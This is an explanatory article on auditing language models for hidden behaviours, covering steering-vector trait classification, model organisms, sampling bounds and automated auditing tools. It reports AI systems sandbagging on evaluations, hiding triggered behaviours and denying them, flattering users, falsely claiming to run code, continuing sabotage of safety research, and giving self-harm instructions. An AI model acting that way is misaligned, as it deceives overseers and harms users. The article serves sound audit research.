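# Elicitation of hidden behaviours in language models for auditing

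## What auditors look for, and the ways a behaviour can be hidden

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. Its conduct comes mostly from training on large amounts of text and feedback, so nobody can tell from its code how it will treat a given user. Developers therefore test a model before release, partly by auditing it, which means investigating it for unwanted behaviours. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Marks and colleagues introduced the term "alignment audit" in 2025 for a systematic check on whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden objectives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for the search for any hidden or unintended behaviour. The broader use is more practical, because an auditor who sees an odd response seldom knows at first whether a hidden objective caused it.

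A hidden behaviour is one that a model can produce but does not show in an auditor's ordinary tests. Auditors typically send the model prompts and read its responses. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, point out that this method is weak because a small change to a prompt can change the response a great deal, and auditors can test only the scenarios they anticipate. Elicitation means trying to make a model show a behaviour or capability it already has. One elicitation procedure steers the model internally towards the behaviour while it writes. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use it to sort behaviours into natural ones, which appear without steering, steerable ones, which are weak until steered, and intractable ones, which the standard procedure does not recover.

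### Who runs audits, and with what access

Developers audit their own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model. Outside organisations also test models, on terms they negotiate with the developer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers received early versions of GPT-5. Those working on cybersecurity and biosafety could try it with and without its safety mitigations, and several organisations could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

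Until recently, such tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is already using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. The nonprofit lab Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot there. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get access to raw chains of thought and at least one internal-only model. OpenAI decides on requests for further access and may request redactions of non-public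 information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information such as governance records and staff interviews. Testing the model is one part of such an audit, and they warn that tests of a model in isolation cannot support every claim a company makes about safety.

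Methods for auditing the model itself divide mainly into black-box and white-box. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. Besides chatting with the model, an auditor can write the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or prefill the response, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue. White-box methods read or change the model's internals, so an auditor needs either the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or a developer willing to give access to the internals. Much white-box research by outsiders therefore uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reading the raw chain of thought counts as a black-box method because the model outputs it as text, but outsiders have needed special permission to see it.

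### Capability, behaviour and confession

Auditors have to distinguish between what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what it says about itself. A programming assistant's ability to write code with a security hole is a capability, and an unremarkable one in any model that understands security well enough to fix such holes. If the assistant puts holes into code when a user has asked for ordinary help, that is a behaviour. If it answers a question about its work with "The code I write is insecure", that is a confession. As *Spilling the Beans* recounts, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to produce insecure code could describe their habit in those words.

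A single success can establish that a model has a capability. A single instance of a behaviour proves that the behaviour exists, but not how often or in which situations it occurs. To study this, Kane and colleagues take behaviours that a model is already known to be capable of and ask which of them it tends to exhibit. A confession is only indirect evidence of a behaviour, and it can mislead in both directions. Sheshadri and colleagues built models that show a behaviour but rarely admit to it. When they steered such models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

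Elicitation may create the behaviour it is meant to reveal. A model trained for long enough on angry replies will write angry replies, whatever its earlier tendencies were. An auditor who uses a strong method therefore needs some way to tell whether it revealed the behaviour or taught it, usually by comparing the result with one for a model or behaviour where there is no reason to suspect anything hidden.

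### Ways a behaviour can be hidden

The simplest way a behaviour can be hidden is by being rare. If a behaviour appears in one response in 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this in their own test prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues had found it earlier in 2026, but only through a large automated search for prompts that make models behave in unexpected ways.

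Other behaviours are frequent under a condition, called the trigger, that the auditor has not thought to set up. Kane and colleagues trained a small model to warn users about clear dangers in their plans, except when the system prompt indicates that responses go to the user without review. A trigger can also be the user's identity. One of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Rare and triggered behaviours can be hard to tell apart, since a behaviour that looks random may have a trigger that nobody has found.

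A behaviour can also stay hidden because it appears only in longer conversations. Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that Gemma3-27b-it, an open-weight model from Google, reliably expresses apparent emotional distress, but Kane and colleagues note that it does so only after several exchanges with the user. An auditor who sent the model only single questions, even thousands of them, could miss this behaviour.

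Safety training hides some behaviours behind a refusal. Zeng and colleagues needed examples of "evil" responses from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to compute a steering vector for the trait. The model refused to write any when its system prompt contained the word "evil", so they got no examples. Such a refusal is normally the right outcome for a user, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the model lacks the tendency or has one that the refusal hides.

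A model can also show a behaviour openly and deny it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to flatter the user, and then not to confess to it. The flattery remains visible in ordinary conversation, so an investigator who chats with the model usually identifies it. The denials would fool only an auditor who relies on asking the model about itself.

The last case is sandbagging, which OpenAI defines as a model intentionally underperforming, or hiding its true capabilities, when it detects an evaluation. For example, a model might recognise virology questions as a safety test and give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Black-box methods may not detect this well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

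However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily hold back. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. The models acted as agents on long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations than in real use, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when tested. In a separate experiment, telling the model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. These findings concern agents' safety decisions, so they don't show how common sandbagging is on capability tests. They suggest that when auditors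 read a model's reasoning, they should pay more attention to what the model thinks the test measures than to whether it has noticed the test.

### Activations, steering, fine-tuning and judges

White-box auditing starts from a model's activations, which are the lists of numbers, or vectors, that each layer computes for every word or word fragment and passes to the next layer. A steering vector is another vector of the same length. To make one, Zeng and colleagues have the model write some responses that show a trait and some that do not, average the activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction that separates the two kinds of response. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes pushes the output towards the trait, and a larger multiple has a stronger effect. Researchers call a steering vector for a character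 trait a persona vector.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the auditor stops adding the vector. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further, after its main training, on a comparatively small set of examples. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. The adapter is small because it represents the changes to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, an adapter of the size Sheshadri and colleagues used (rank 64) has about one million weights, compared with 64 million in the full table.

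These tests produce far more responses than people can read, so a second language model, called an LLM judge, scores them using written instructions. Zeng and colleagues' judge rates how strongly a response expresses a trait from 0 to 100. Judges make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when the behaviour is rare. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) scored models that had not been trained to show the target behaviours, on prompts that should not have provoked them. Their judge still counted 0.02% of the responses as positive, which they attributed to flaws in the prompts and in the judging. That is twice the frequency of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

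### Why auditors test their methods on model organisms

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was nothing to find or the method failed. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour and check whether an audit method finds it. They call this a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists experiment on. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, trained models to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. The behaviour is deliberately silly, but it has a trigger and a reaction, as a more worrying one would. Kane and colleagues pair each of their five organisms with a control, a model with similar training but without the hidden behaviour, so that they can detect false alarms as well as misses.

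The main doubt is whether success on model organisms carries over to models whose hidden behaviours arose in ordinary training. Researchers usually make model organisms by fine-tuning a finished model on data about one narrow behaviour, which can leave traces that ordinary training would not. Minder and colleagues showed that the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models is often enough to reveal the behaviour, and that their methods work less well when unrelated data is mixed into the training. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that behaviours that emerge more diffusely could be harder to find than those in their own models.

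Szablewski and colleagues tested this doubt directly. They trained 61 organisms by seven methods and tried to match how often the organisms in each family showed the behaviour, so that none would be easier to detect just because its behaviour was stronger. Their most realistic method put the behaviour into the model's original training data. White-box tools often did worse on these organisms than on the standard kind, and generally did much worse still on organisms that learned the behaviour from another organism's responses. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. All the models were small, at about one billion parameters. Still, this is good evidence that a high score on one set of organisms may depend heavily on how they were trained.

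The distortion can also make the auditor's work harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined organisms that other groups had released and found that the training had damaged many of them. In one collection, the organisms scored on average 86% of the original model's result on a test of conversation. Across 19 organisms from another collection, the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that a damaged organism can make a tool look worse than it is, so auditors can't correct for the distortion simply by lowering all scores.

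Testing on behaviours that nobody planted would avoid the difficulty, as Kane and colleagues do with Gemma's distress and Qwen's false claims to have run code. Such cases are scarce, though, because somebody must first find the behaviour by other means. The comparison is also less clean than with model organisms, because the controls are models and behaviours in which nobody has yet found anything hidden.

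## The three classes and the rule that assigns them

Zeng and colleagues use steering vectors to measure a model's traits. They steer the model towards a trait with increasing strength and classify the trait as natural, steerable or intractable according to how the responses change. Researchers usually use steering vectors to control a model's behaviour, for example to make it more or less sarcastic.

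Verbal descriptions of the three classes don't specify how strong a trait must be at baseline or how much steering must amplify it, so two auditors could classify the same results differently. Numerical cutoffs settle most cases, but they leave some gaps, a few of which affect what an auditor may conclude.

### Two scores and two cutoffs

For each trait, Zeng and colleagues prepared 40 questions that might bring it out. The model answered them at six steering strengths, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, with the vector added at one layer at a time. The basic set of layers was 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, then scored each response for the trait from 0 to 100.

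The baseline score, B, is the average score at strength 0 over all questions and layers. At strength 0 nothing is added to the activations, so the layer makes no difference, and averaging over layers only combines repeated runs.

The gain, D (written Δ in their paper), compares the strongest steering with none. Write s(ℓ, α) for the average score when the vector is added at layer ℓ with strength α. With n layers,

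D = (1/n) × Σ [s(ℓ, 2.5) − s(ℓ, 0)], summed over the n layers.

A negative D means that steering towards the trait made it weaker. The rule is then:

- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and D is at most 10.
- It is steerable if B is below 70 and D is at least 10, and the scores trend upwards with strength in at least one layer.
- It is intractable if B is below 70 and D is at most 10, or if the procedure cannot produce a usable contrast between responses with and without the trait.

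The upward-trend condition will seldom matter, because an average gain of 10 or more requires a gain of at least 10 in some layer. The cutoff of 70 matters more, because a trait can score 69 without any steering and still count as steerable, even though steerable traits are defined as "minimally expressed at baseline". Nobody would need steering to notice a trait with that score. An auditor therefore can't assume that a steerable trait is hidden, and should report B along with the label.

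### Three invented traits

The traits and scores in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Invented trait | Score without steering (B) | Scores at strength 2.5, layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | Gains | D | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedantic | 30 | 32, 45, 70, 55, 33 | 2, 15, 40, 25, 3 | 17 | Steerable |
| Courteous | 84 | 85, 86, 88, 84, 82 | 1, 2, 4, 0, −2 | 1 | Natural |
| Boastful | 12 | 12, 14, 19, 15, 10 | 0, 2, 7, 3, −2 | 2 | Intractable |

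For "pedantic", B is 30, which rules out the natural class. The five gains add up to 85, so D is 85/5 = 17, which is above 10. The trait is therefore steerable if the scores at layer 15 climb steadily from 30 to 70 as the strength rises.

"Courteous" has a baseline of 84 and hardly changes. Its gains add up to 5, so D is 1 and the trait is natural. "Boastful" also hardly changes, with a D of 2, but its baseline is 12. It is intractable only because of that low baseline, since the rule treats the two gains in the same way.

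### Traits that fall outside the rule

Two cutoffs divide traits into four groups, but the rule covers only three. A trait with a baseline of at least 70 and a gain above 10 has no class, because its gain is too large for "natural" and its baseline is too high for "steerable" or "intractable".

This happened with "optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b, which had a B of 76.0 and a D of 10.3. Zeng and colleagues call the trait steerable, although their written rule excludes that, and describe it as borderline on both cutoffs. D is certainly borderline. For the traits with full records, the scores of single responses had a standard deviation of about 15 points, with about 200 responses for each combination of layer and strength. If "optimistic" behaved similarly, chance could shift D by up to about one point, so a D of 10.3 would be indistinguishable from one of 9.9, which would have made the trait natural.

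Other traits could fall into the gap by a wide margin. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models express a trait at a requested average intensity of 20, 40, 60 or 80. For optimism in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, they could reach only 80, because they could only increase the trait and the model's unsteered score was evidently already above 60. An ordinary steering vector raised the score to 97.7, a gain of roughly 18 points or more from a baseline between 60 and 80. If the baseline was 75, the trait would not belong to any class.

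Zeng and colleagues tested how much their labels depend on the cutoffs by changing one cutoff at a time. With a gain cutoff of 5 or 15 instead of 10, at most 10 of the 53 traits (nearly a fifth) changed class in any one model. With a baseline cutoff of 65 or 75 instead of 70, no label changed. They conclude that the cutoffs are not finely tuned, and that the labels sort traits into rough groups rather than classify each trait precisely.

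The result for the baseline cutoff is hard to reconcile with the written rule. Six traits, five in Qwen3-8B and one in gpt-oss-20b, have baselines within 5 points of 70, and almost any trait in this range should gain, lose or change a label as the cutoff moves. For example, a trait with a B of 72 and a D of 3 is natural with the cutoff at 70 and intractable with the cutoff at 75. If its D were 20, it would have no class at 70 and be steerable at 75.

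Zeng and colleagues also propose a simpler test, which predicts the class from the baseline B alone. It predicts steerable whenever B is below 70, unless the model refuses to write examples of the trait. Oddly, in nine cases the test predicted steerable but the full procedure returned natural, which should require a B of at least 70.

The researchers may have called a trait steerable based on its gain, whatever its baseline, and kept "intractable" for clear failures. That would explain all of this, but it is a guess. The nine cases could also have arisen because the shorter test, which can use as few as 20 questions, may measure a somewhat different baseline. Either way, an auditor who applies the written rule to the same scores may not get the published labels.

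### The ceiling on the gain

The judge's scale stops at 100, so steering can raise a trait's score by at most 100 − B. If the baseline B is above 90, D is below 10 whatever effect steering has, and the trait is always labelled natural. This label is not evidence that the model resists steering on the trait, because the score could not rise much even if the vector had a strong effect.

The ceiling also distorts comparisons below 90. A trait that rises from 88 to 97 gains 9 points and covers three quarters of the distance to 100, while one that rises from 10 to 21 gains 11 points but covers only about an eighth. If these are the average gains over all layers, the rule classifies the first trait as natural and the second as steerable.

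Steering in the opposite direction would help here, because a trait that scores 95 still has plenty of room to fall. If subtracting the vector lowers the score to 40, the vector does affect the trait. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, both adds and subtracts the vector and records the best gain each way. Zeng and colleagues did not test negative strengths systematically, so their natural class may mix traits that steering cannot move with traits that it can only lower.

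The rule also sets no lower limit on D, so "humorous" still counts as natural even though steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27.4 points on average. An auditor who saw only the label would miss this fall, whose size suggests that the vector did not capture humour or that strong steering spoiled the responses.

### What the averages leave out

Suppose a trait with a baseline of 20 gains 0, 0, 40, 5 and 0 points at the five layers. The average gain is 9, so the trait counts as intractable, even though steering at layer 15 tripled its score.

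Real models can respond this unevenly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts for which steering had no effect at the middle layer, where it is usually tried. Steering worked for these concepts only at late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model and layer 13 in an OLMo model.

The number of layers tested also affects the average, since every layer without an effect lowers it. Zeng and colleagues tested five layers for some traits and six or seven for others. Gains that add up to 65 average 13 over five layers, but 9.3 over seven if the two extra layers contribute nothing. They report that the extra layers shifted some gains by a few points without changing any label.

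An auditor could use the best layer instead of the average, but the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true gain. Raj deals with this by choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another. Across four models and seven behaviours, the gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. This looks like a practical improvement on averaging, although Raj measured the probability of choosing one of two fixed answers rather than a judge's score of free text.

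D also leaves out what happens between strength 0 and the maximum. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, towards 50 behaviours. Expression generally rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the responses became less coherent. Under the rule, a trait that climbs from 20 to 55 at strength 1 and drops back to 25 at strength 2.5 gains only 5 points. Bas and Novak used a different range of strengths, so we can't tell from their results how often 2.5 is past the peak for the models that Zeng and colleagues tested.

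The same steering strength can also be mild for one trait and destructive for another. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a strength of 3 made the model's output collapse with a vector for deference but not with one for autonomy. An auditor should therefore look at the scores for each layer and strength before accepting that a trait is intractable. The procedure has already produced these scores, so checking them takes almost no extra work.

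### Three failures with one label

"Intractable" covers three situations that have little in common.

Sometimes the model refuses to write examples of the trait, as gpt-oss-20b did with "evil". Without those examples there is no vector, so the steering test can't run and D is undefined.

In other cases the vector exists but the dose-response is flat. This may mean that the model lacks the tendency, or that the vector is a poor one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) examined why steering works for some behaviours and not others, using 36 sets of questions and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the examples with and without a behaviour were well separated along the vector, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction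 is a bad approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. A model could therefore have such a behaviour and barely respond to its vector.

Finally, a trait may not show up in answers to single questions. This procedure could easily miss behaviour like the apparent distress of Gemma3-27b-it, which emerges only after several exchanges. The limitation also affects natural traits. Zeng and colleagues define trustworthiness partly as giving stable guidance across a conversation, and both of their models came out as naturally trustworthy. Single answers can show honesty or caution, but they can't show whether guidance stays stable.

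After a refusal, the auditor needs another source of examples. A flat response is a reason to try other layers or another steering method, and a trait that depends on conversation needs longer tests. Only a flat response suggests that the tendency is absent, and this evidence is weak until other methods have failed too. An auditor who reports "intractable" should therefore say which of the three occurred.

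### What a label applies to

A label such as "steerable" applies to a trait only for a particular combination of model, questions, judge and steering method. Changing any of these may change the trait's class.

The clearest evidence is for the effect of the steering method on a trait's class. Jin and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards "evil" with two methods, using the same questions and judge, and counted only settings at which the responses stayed reasonably coherent. The trait's peak score was 3.3 with a vector made by subtracting averages and 71.5 with a small network trained to adjust the activations. Under the cutoffs, the trait is intractable by the first method and steerable by the second. Some of this behaviour may have come from training the network, since its training data consisted of responses that express the trait. But Qwen3-8B itself wrote those responses when instructed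 to play a part, so it could at least produce them already.

Zeng and colleagues classify "evil" in Qwen3-8B as steerable, using the simpler kind of vector. A likely reason is that their rule sets no minimum for coherence, so a response can count towards the gain even if strong steering has damaged it. Differences in layers, steering strengths and judge could also have contributed.

Even a large gain does not show that the model stores the trait along the steering direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) tested two models and five traits in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and found that geometrically different vectors changed behaviour in the same way. "Steerable" therefore describes only how the outputs change when a steering vector is applied.

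The choice of judge affects B in particular. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models that grade essays. On one collection of essays, the models' average severity differed by 15% to 33% of the scoring range, depending on the essay set, whereas two trained human raters differed by about 1%. On a scale of 0 to 100, a 15-point difference would move a trait from 78 to 63, across the baseline cutoff. A judge that is equally severe with every response leaves D unchanged, because D is a difference. But the judges in this study also tended to overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones, and a judge that did the same with responses would shrink D too.

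Even the same judge can give different results on a different scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini, a model from OpenAI, rate the same answers out of 5 and out of 100, and converted the ratings to a common scale. The average was lower with the scale of 100, by 4.1 points on difficult open-ended prompts but only 0.7 points on a test of following instructions. Both studies concern the quality of answers and essays, so the effect on trait scores could be smaller or larger. Zeng and colleagues compared their judge with GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, on three traits and found similar baselines and curves, which is reassuring for those three. They acknowledge that they would need an independent judge to rule out bias when gpt-oss-20b scores its own responses.

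The choice of questions matters just as much. One of the 40 questions for "humorous" is "Tell me a joke", which almost any model would answer with a joke. A set full of such requests would make humour look natural in models that are never funny unprompted, while a set full of questions about tax law would have the opposite effect.

Finally, a label from chat may not hold when the same model works as an agent, using tools over several steps. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured dose-response curves in both settings. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, steering reached half of its full effect at a strength of about 33 in chat and about 21 in the agent setting. An auditor who tested both at a strength of 25 would find less than half the effect in chat and more than half in the agent setting. For Llama 3.1 8B, agents instead needed slightly stronger steering than chat.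 In all five cases that Pinto could score, the effect was larger in the agent setting at some strengths and larger in chat at others. An auditor therefore can't use a fixed factor to convert a gain measured at one strength in chat into a gain for agents, and has to measure agents directly if they matter to the audit.

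## Testing whether a behaviour appears at baseline

An auditor normally starts by checking whether the model shows the behaviour without any intervention. This requires no access to the model's internals, and if the behaviour appears under ordinary prompts, the auditor did not create it by steering or training. Later tests also depend on this one, because the auditor can't interpret an increase under steering without knowing how often the behaviour appeared before.

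### From a description to a score

The auditor first has to write a definition of the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues describe both the high and low ends of each trait. A highly sycophantic model, for example, defers too much to the user's views and agrees regardless of the evidence, while a model at the low end keeps to accurate positions and disagrees respectfully. Without a description of the low end, a judge could easily mistake politeness for sycophancy.

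A good prompt gives the model an opportunity to show the behaviour without asking for it. One of the questions for apathy comes from a user who lost their job yesterday, feels overwhelmed and wants advice. An apathetic model will answer, but with little effort. Zeng and colleagues generated their questions under written rules, which required each question to make sense on its own and the questions to vary in length. They sent the questions without a system prompt. Most products add one, so an auditor testing a particular product should use its system prompt and settings.

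A model's responses are partly random, so the auditor should sample more than one. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly shows how consistent the responses to it are, while adding prompts covers more situations. If the total number of responses is limited, using more prompts is usually the better way to find a hidden behaviour.

The judge needs precise instructions. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a series of yes/no questions for each behaviour. An early version for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. To fix such errors, a person labelled a batch of transcripts, and a language model rewrote the questions wherever the judge disagreed with the labels. The researchers repeated this until the judge's answers consistently matched the person's.

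The person read only transcripts that an automated search had picked out, so this check is better at finding false alarms than misses. To find misses, an auditor should also read responses that the judge scored low. A random sample of these won't help much if the behaviour is rare, because when 1% of responses show it, 200 random responses contain about two examples. Running the judge on a model organism that often shows the behaviour gives the auditor many more examples.

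A second judge model costs less than human readers. Both judges should score responses from a third model, as in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, so that neither scores its own responses. But two language models can make the same mistake, so human labels are still the better check.

### How strongly and how often

A mean score measures how strongly a model expresses a behaviour on average, but it can hide how often the behaviour occurs. For example, a model that scores 4 out of 100 on every response has the same mean as one that scores 0 on 96% of its responses and 100 on the other 4%. Users of the first model would hardly notice the behaviour, but the second would produce about 40,000 extreme responses in a million conversations.

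Something similar happened when Zeng and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-20b that somebody else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. When they instructed it not to be evil, its responses had a mean evil score of only 3.79, but a standard deviation of 17.38. Scores can't fall below 0, so a spread that wide around so low a mean requires some very high scores. The real distribution was surely less tidy, but if every response had scored either 0 or one fixed higher value, about 4.5% of them would have scored about 83.

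The rule for the three classes uses only the mean score. A model that gives an extreme response 4% of the time has a baseline score of 4, far below the cutoff of 70 for a natural trait, although its users would see the behaviour regularly. An auditor should therefore also report the share of responses that score above a threshold chosen before the test.

### What a clean sample rules out

Often the behaviour doesn't appear at all. If its true rate is p, and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing none in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

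(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is good for samples of 50 or more.

| Responses, none showing the behaviour | 95% upper bound on the rate | Occurrences this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

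An auditor who finds no sign of the behaviour in 200 responses can't rule out that the model shows it in 1.5% of conversations, or 15,000 in a million. The true rate may well be zero, but if it were 1.5%, about one audit in 20 would still find nothing in 200 responses.

The calculation also assumes that the responses are independent, which they often aren't. For example, an auditor might collect 200 responses by sampling five answers to each of 40 questions. If the question alone determines whether the behaviour appears, the five answers to each question will all agree, so the auditor effectively has 40 observations and the bound is about 7%. In most cases the correct bound will be between 1.5% and 7%, depending on how similar the answers to each question are.

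The bound also rises if the judge misses true cases. If the judge catches only 80% of them, 200 clean responses are consistent with a rate of up to about 1.9%. False positives matter more in large samples. At the 0.02% false-positive rate that Szablewski and colleagues observed, a judge would flag about six of 30,000 responses from a model without the behaviour, so someone has to read the flagged responses before reporting them.

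More importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of prompt that the auditor sampled. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the user writes in Portuguese, which happens in 10% of real conversations. An auditor who tests only in English could collect a million clean responses and still miss the behaviour.

The starting point of a conversation can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examines whether models sabotage AI safety research. In some of its tests, the model has to continue work in which sabotage is already under way. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. An ordinary user would seldom create this situation, and an auditor can't infer from these rates how often the same models would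 start sabotage themselves.

### Forecasting from small samples

Few auditors can read millions of responses, so researchers have tried to predict rare behaviour from smaller tests. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe the best-known method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each prompt, they estimate the probability, however small, that the model responds with the behaviour. They can do this by sampling many responses to the prompt or, when the behaviour is a specific text, by computing the probability that the model assigns to that text.

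They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, this growth should be regular. In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 10,000 prompts with a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third when the number of prompts grows another hundredfold, the worst of a million prompts will have a probability of about one in 460. An auditor who sampled each of the 10,000 prompts once would probably not have seen the behaviour.

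Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, including when the behaviour was helping with dangerous chemistry. The forecasts improve on the 3/n bound, which doesn't measure how close the model came to misbehaving. But they are still reliable only if future prompts resemble the tested ones, so they would miss the Portuguese speakers in the example above and can't account for users who deliberately search for a weakness.

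Transluce trained language models to write realistic prompts that bring out a given behaviour, as it explains on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page. From the results, it computes a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the responses meet a written description of the behaviour. This can establish a minimum frequency for the behaviour, whereas the 3/n calculation gives a maximum.

### Automated auditors

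Writing prompts by hand is slow, and single questions can't reveal behaviour that develops over a conversation. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri automates much of this work. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. A language model, the auditor, then acts it out with the model under test by playing the user, inventing the results of any tools that model calls, and adapting to what that model does. A judge scores the finished conversation for many kinds of unwanted behaviour.

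The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first tests, on 14 models, found deception and attempts at whistleblowing. Anthropic noted that some models tried to report a company even when its supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. These models may be following the cues of a familiar story. If so, the test partly measures how the scenario is written.

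After Petri's release in October 2025, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the conversations more realistic, so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests. Anthropic then handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0, released in May 2026, separates the auditor from the model under test so that researchers can adjust each independently.

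Petri is useful for finding out what kinds of problem a model has. It is less useful for measuring how common a problem is, because its auditor model keeps trying to elicit bad behaviour, which most users don't do. It also explores only the situations that somebody has described to it.

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It works in four stages. A language model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, invents many scenarios that might bring it out, and acts them out with the model under test. A judge then scores the conversations. Bloom reports both the average score and the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10, so a few extreme cases still show up when the average is low.

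Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviours. They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and their best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those labels. That is good agreement for ranking conversations, but scores near the threshold of 7 could still be wrong. Bloom's ability to write new scenarios is also useful because, as Anthropic points out, a fixed set of test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless.

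Bloom measures how often a behaviour appears in scenarios that a language model invented to provoke it. These rates work well for comparing models or successive versions of one model. To estimate how often real users will encounter the behaviour, an auditor would also need to know how often real conversations resemble those scenarios.

### Large searches for prompts

Some behaviours appear only in response to prompts that nobody would think to test. In *WeirdChat*, published by Transluce in July 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues searched for such prompts in two ways. The black-box method generates a very large number of prompts and tries them all. The white-box method uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes prompts and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to the behaviour.

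Chowdhury and colleagues applied these methods to six open-weight models and grouped the successful prompts into more than 1,300 patterns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for self-harm to a user who had asked for a ritual to seal a friendship. The researchers don't yet know why the models do these things.

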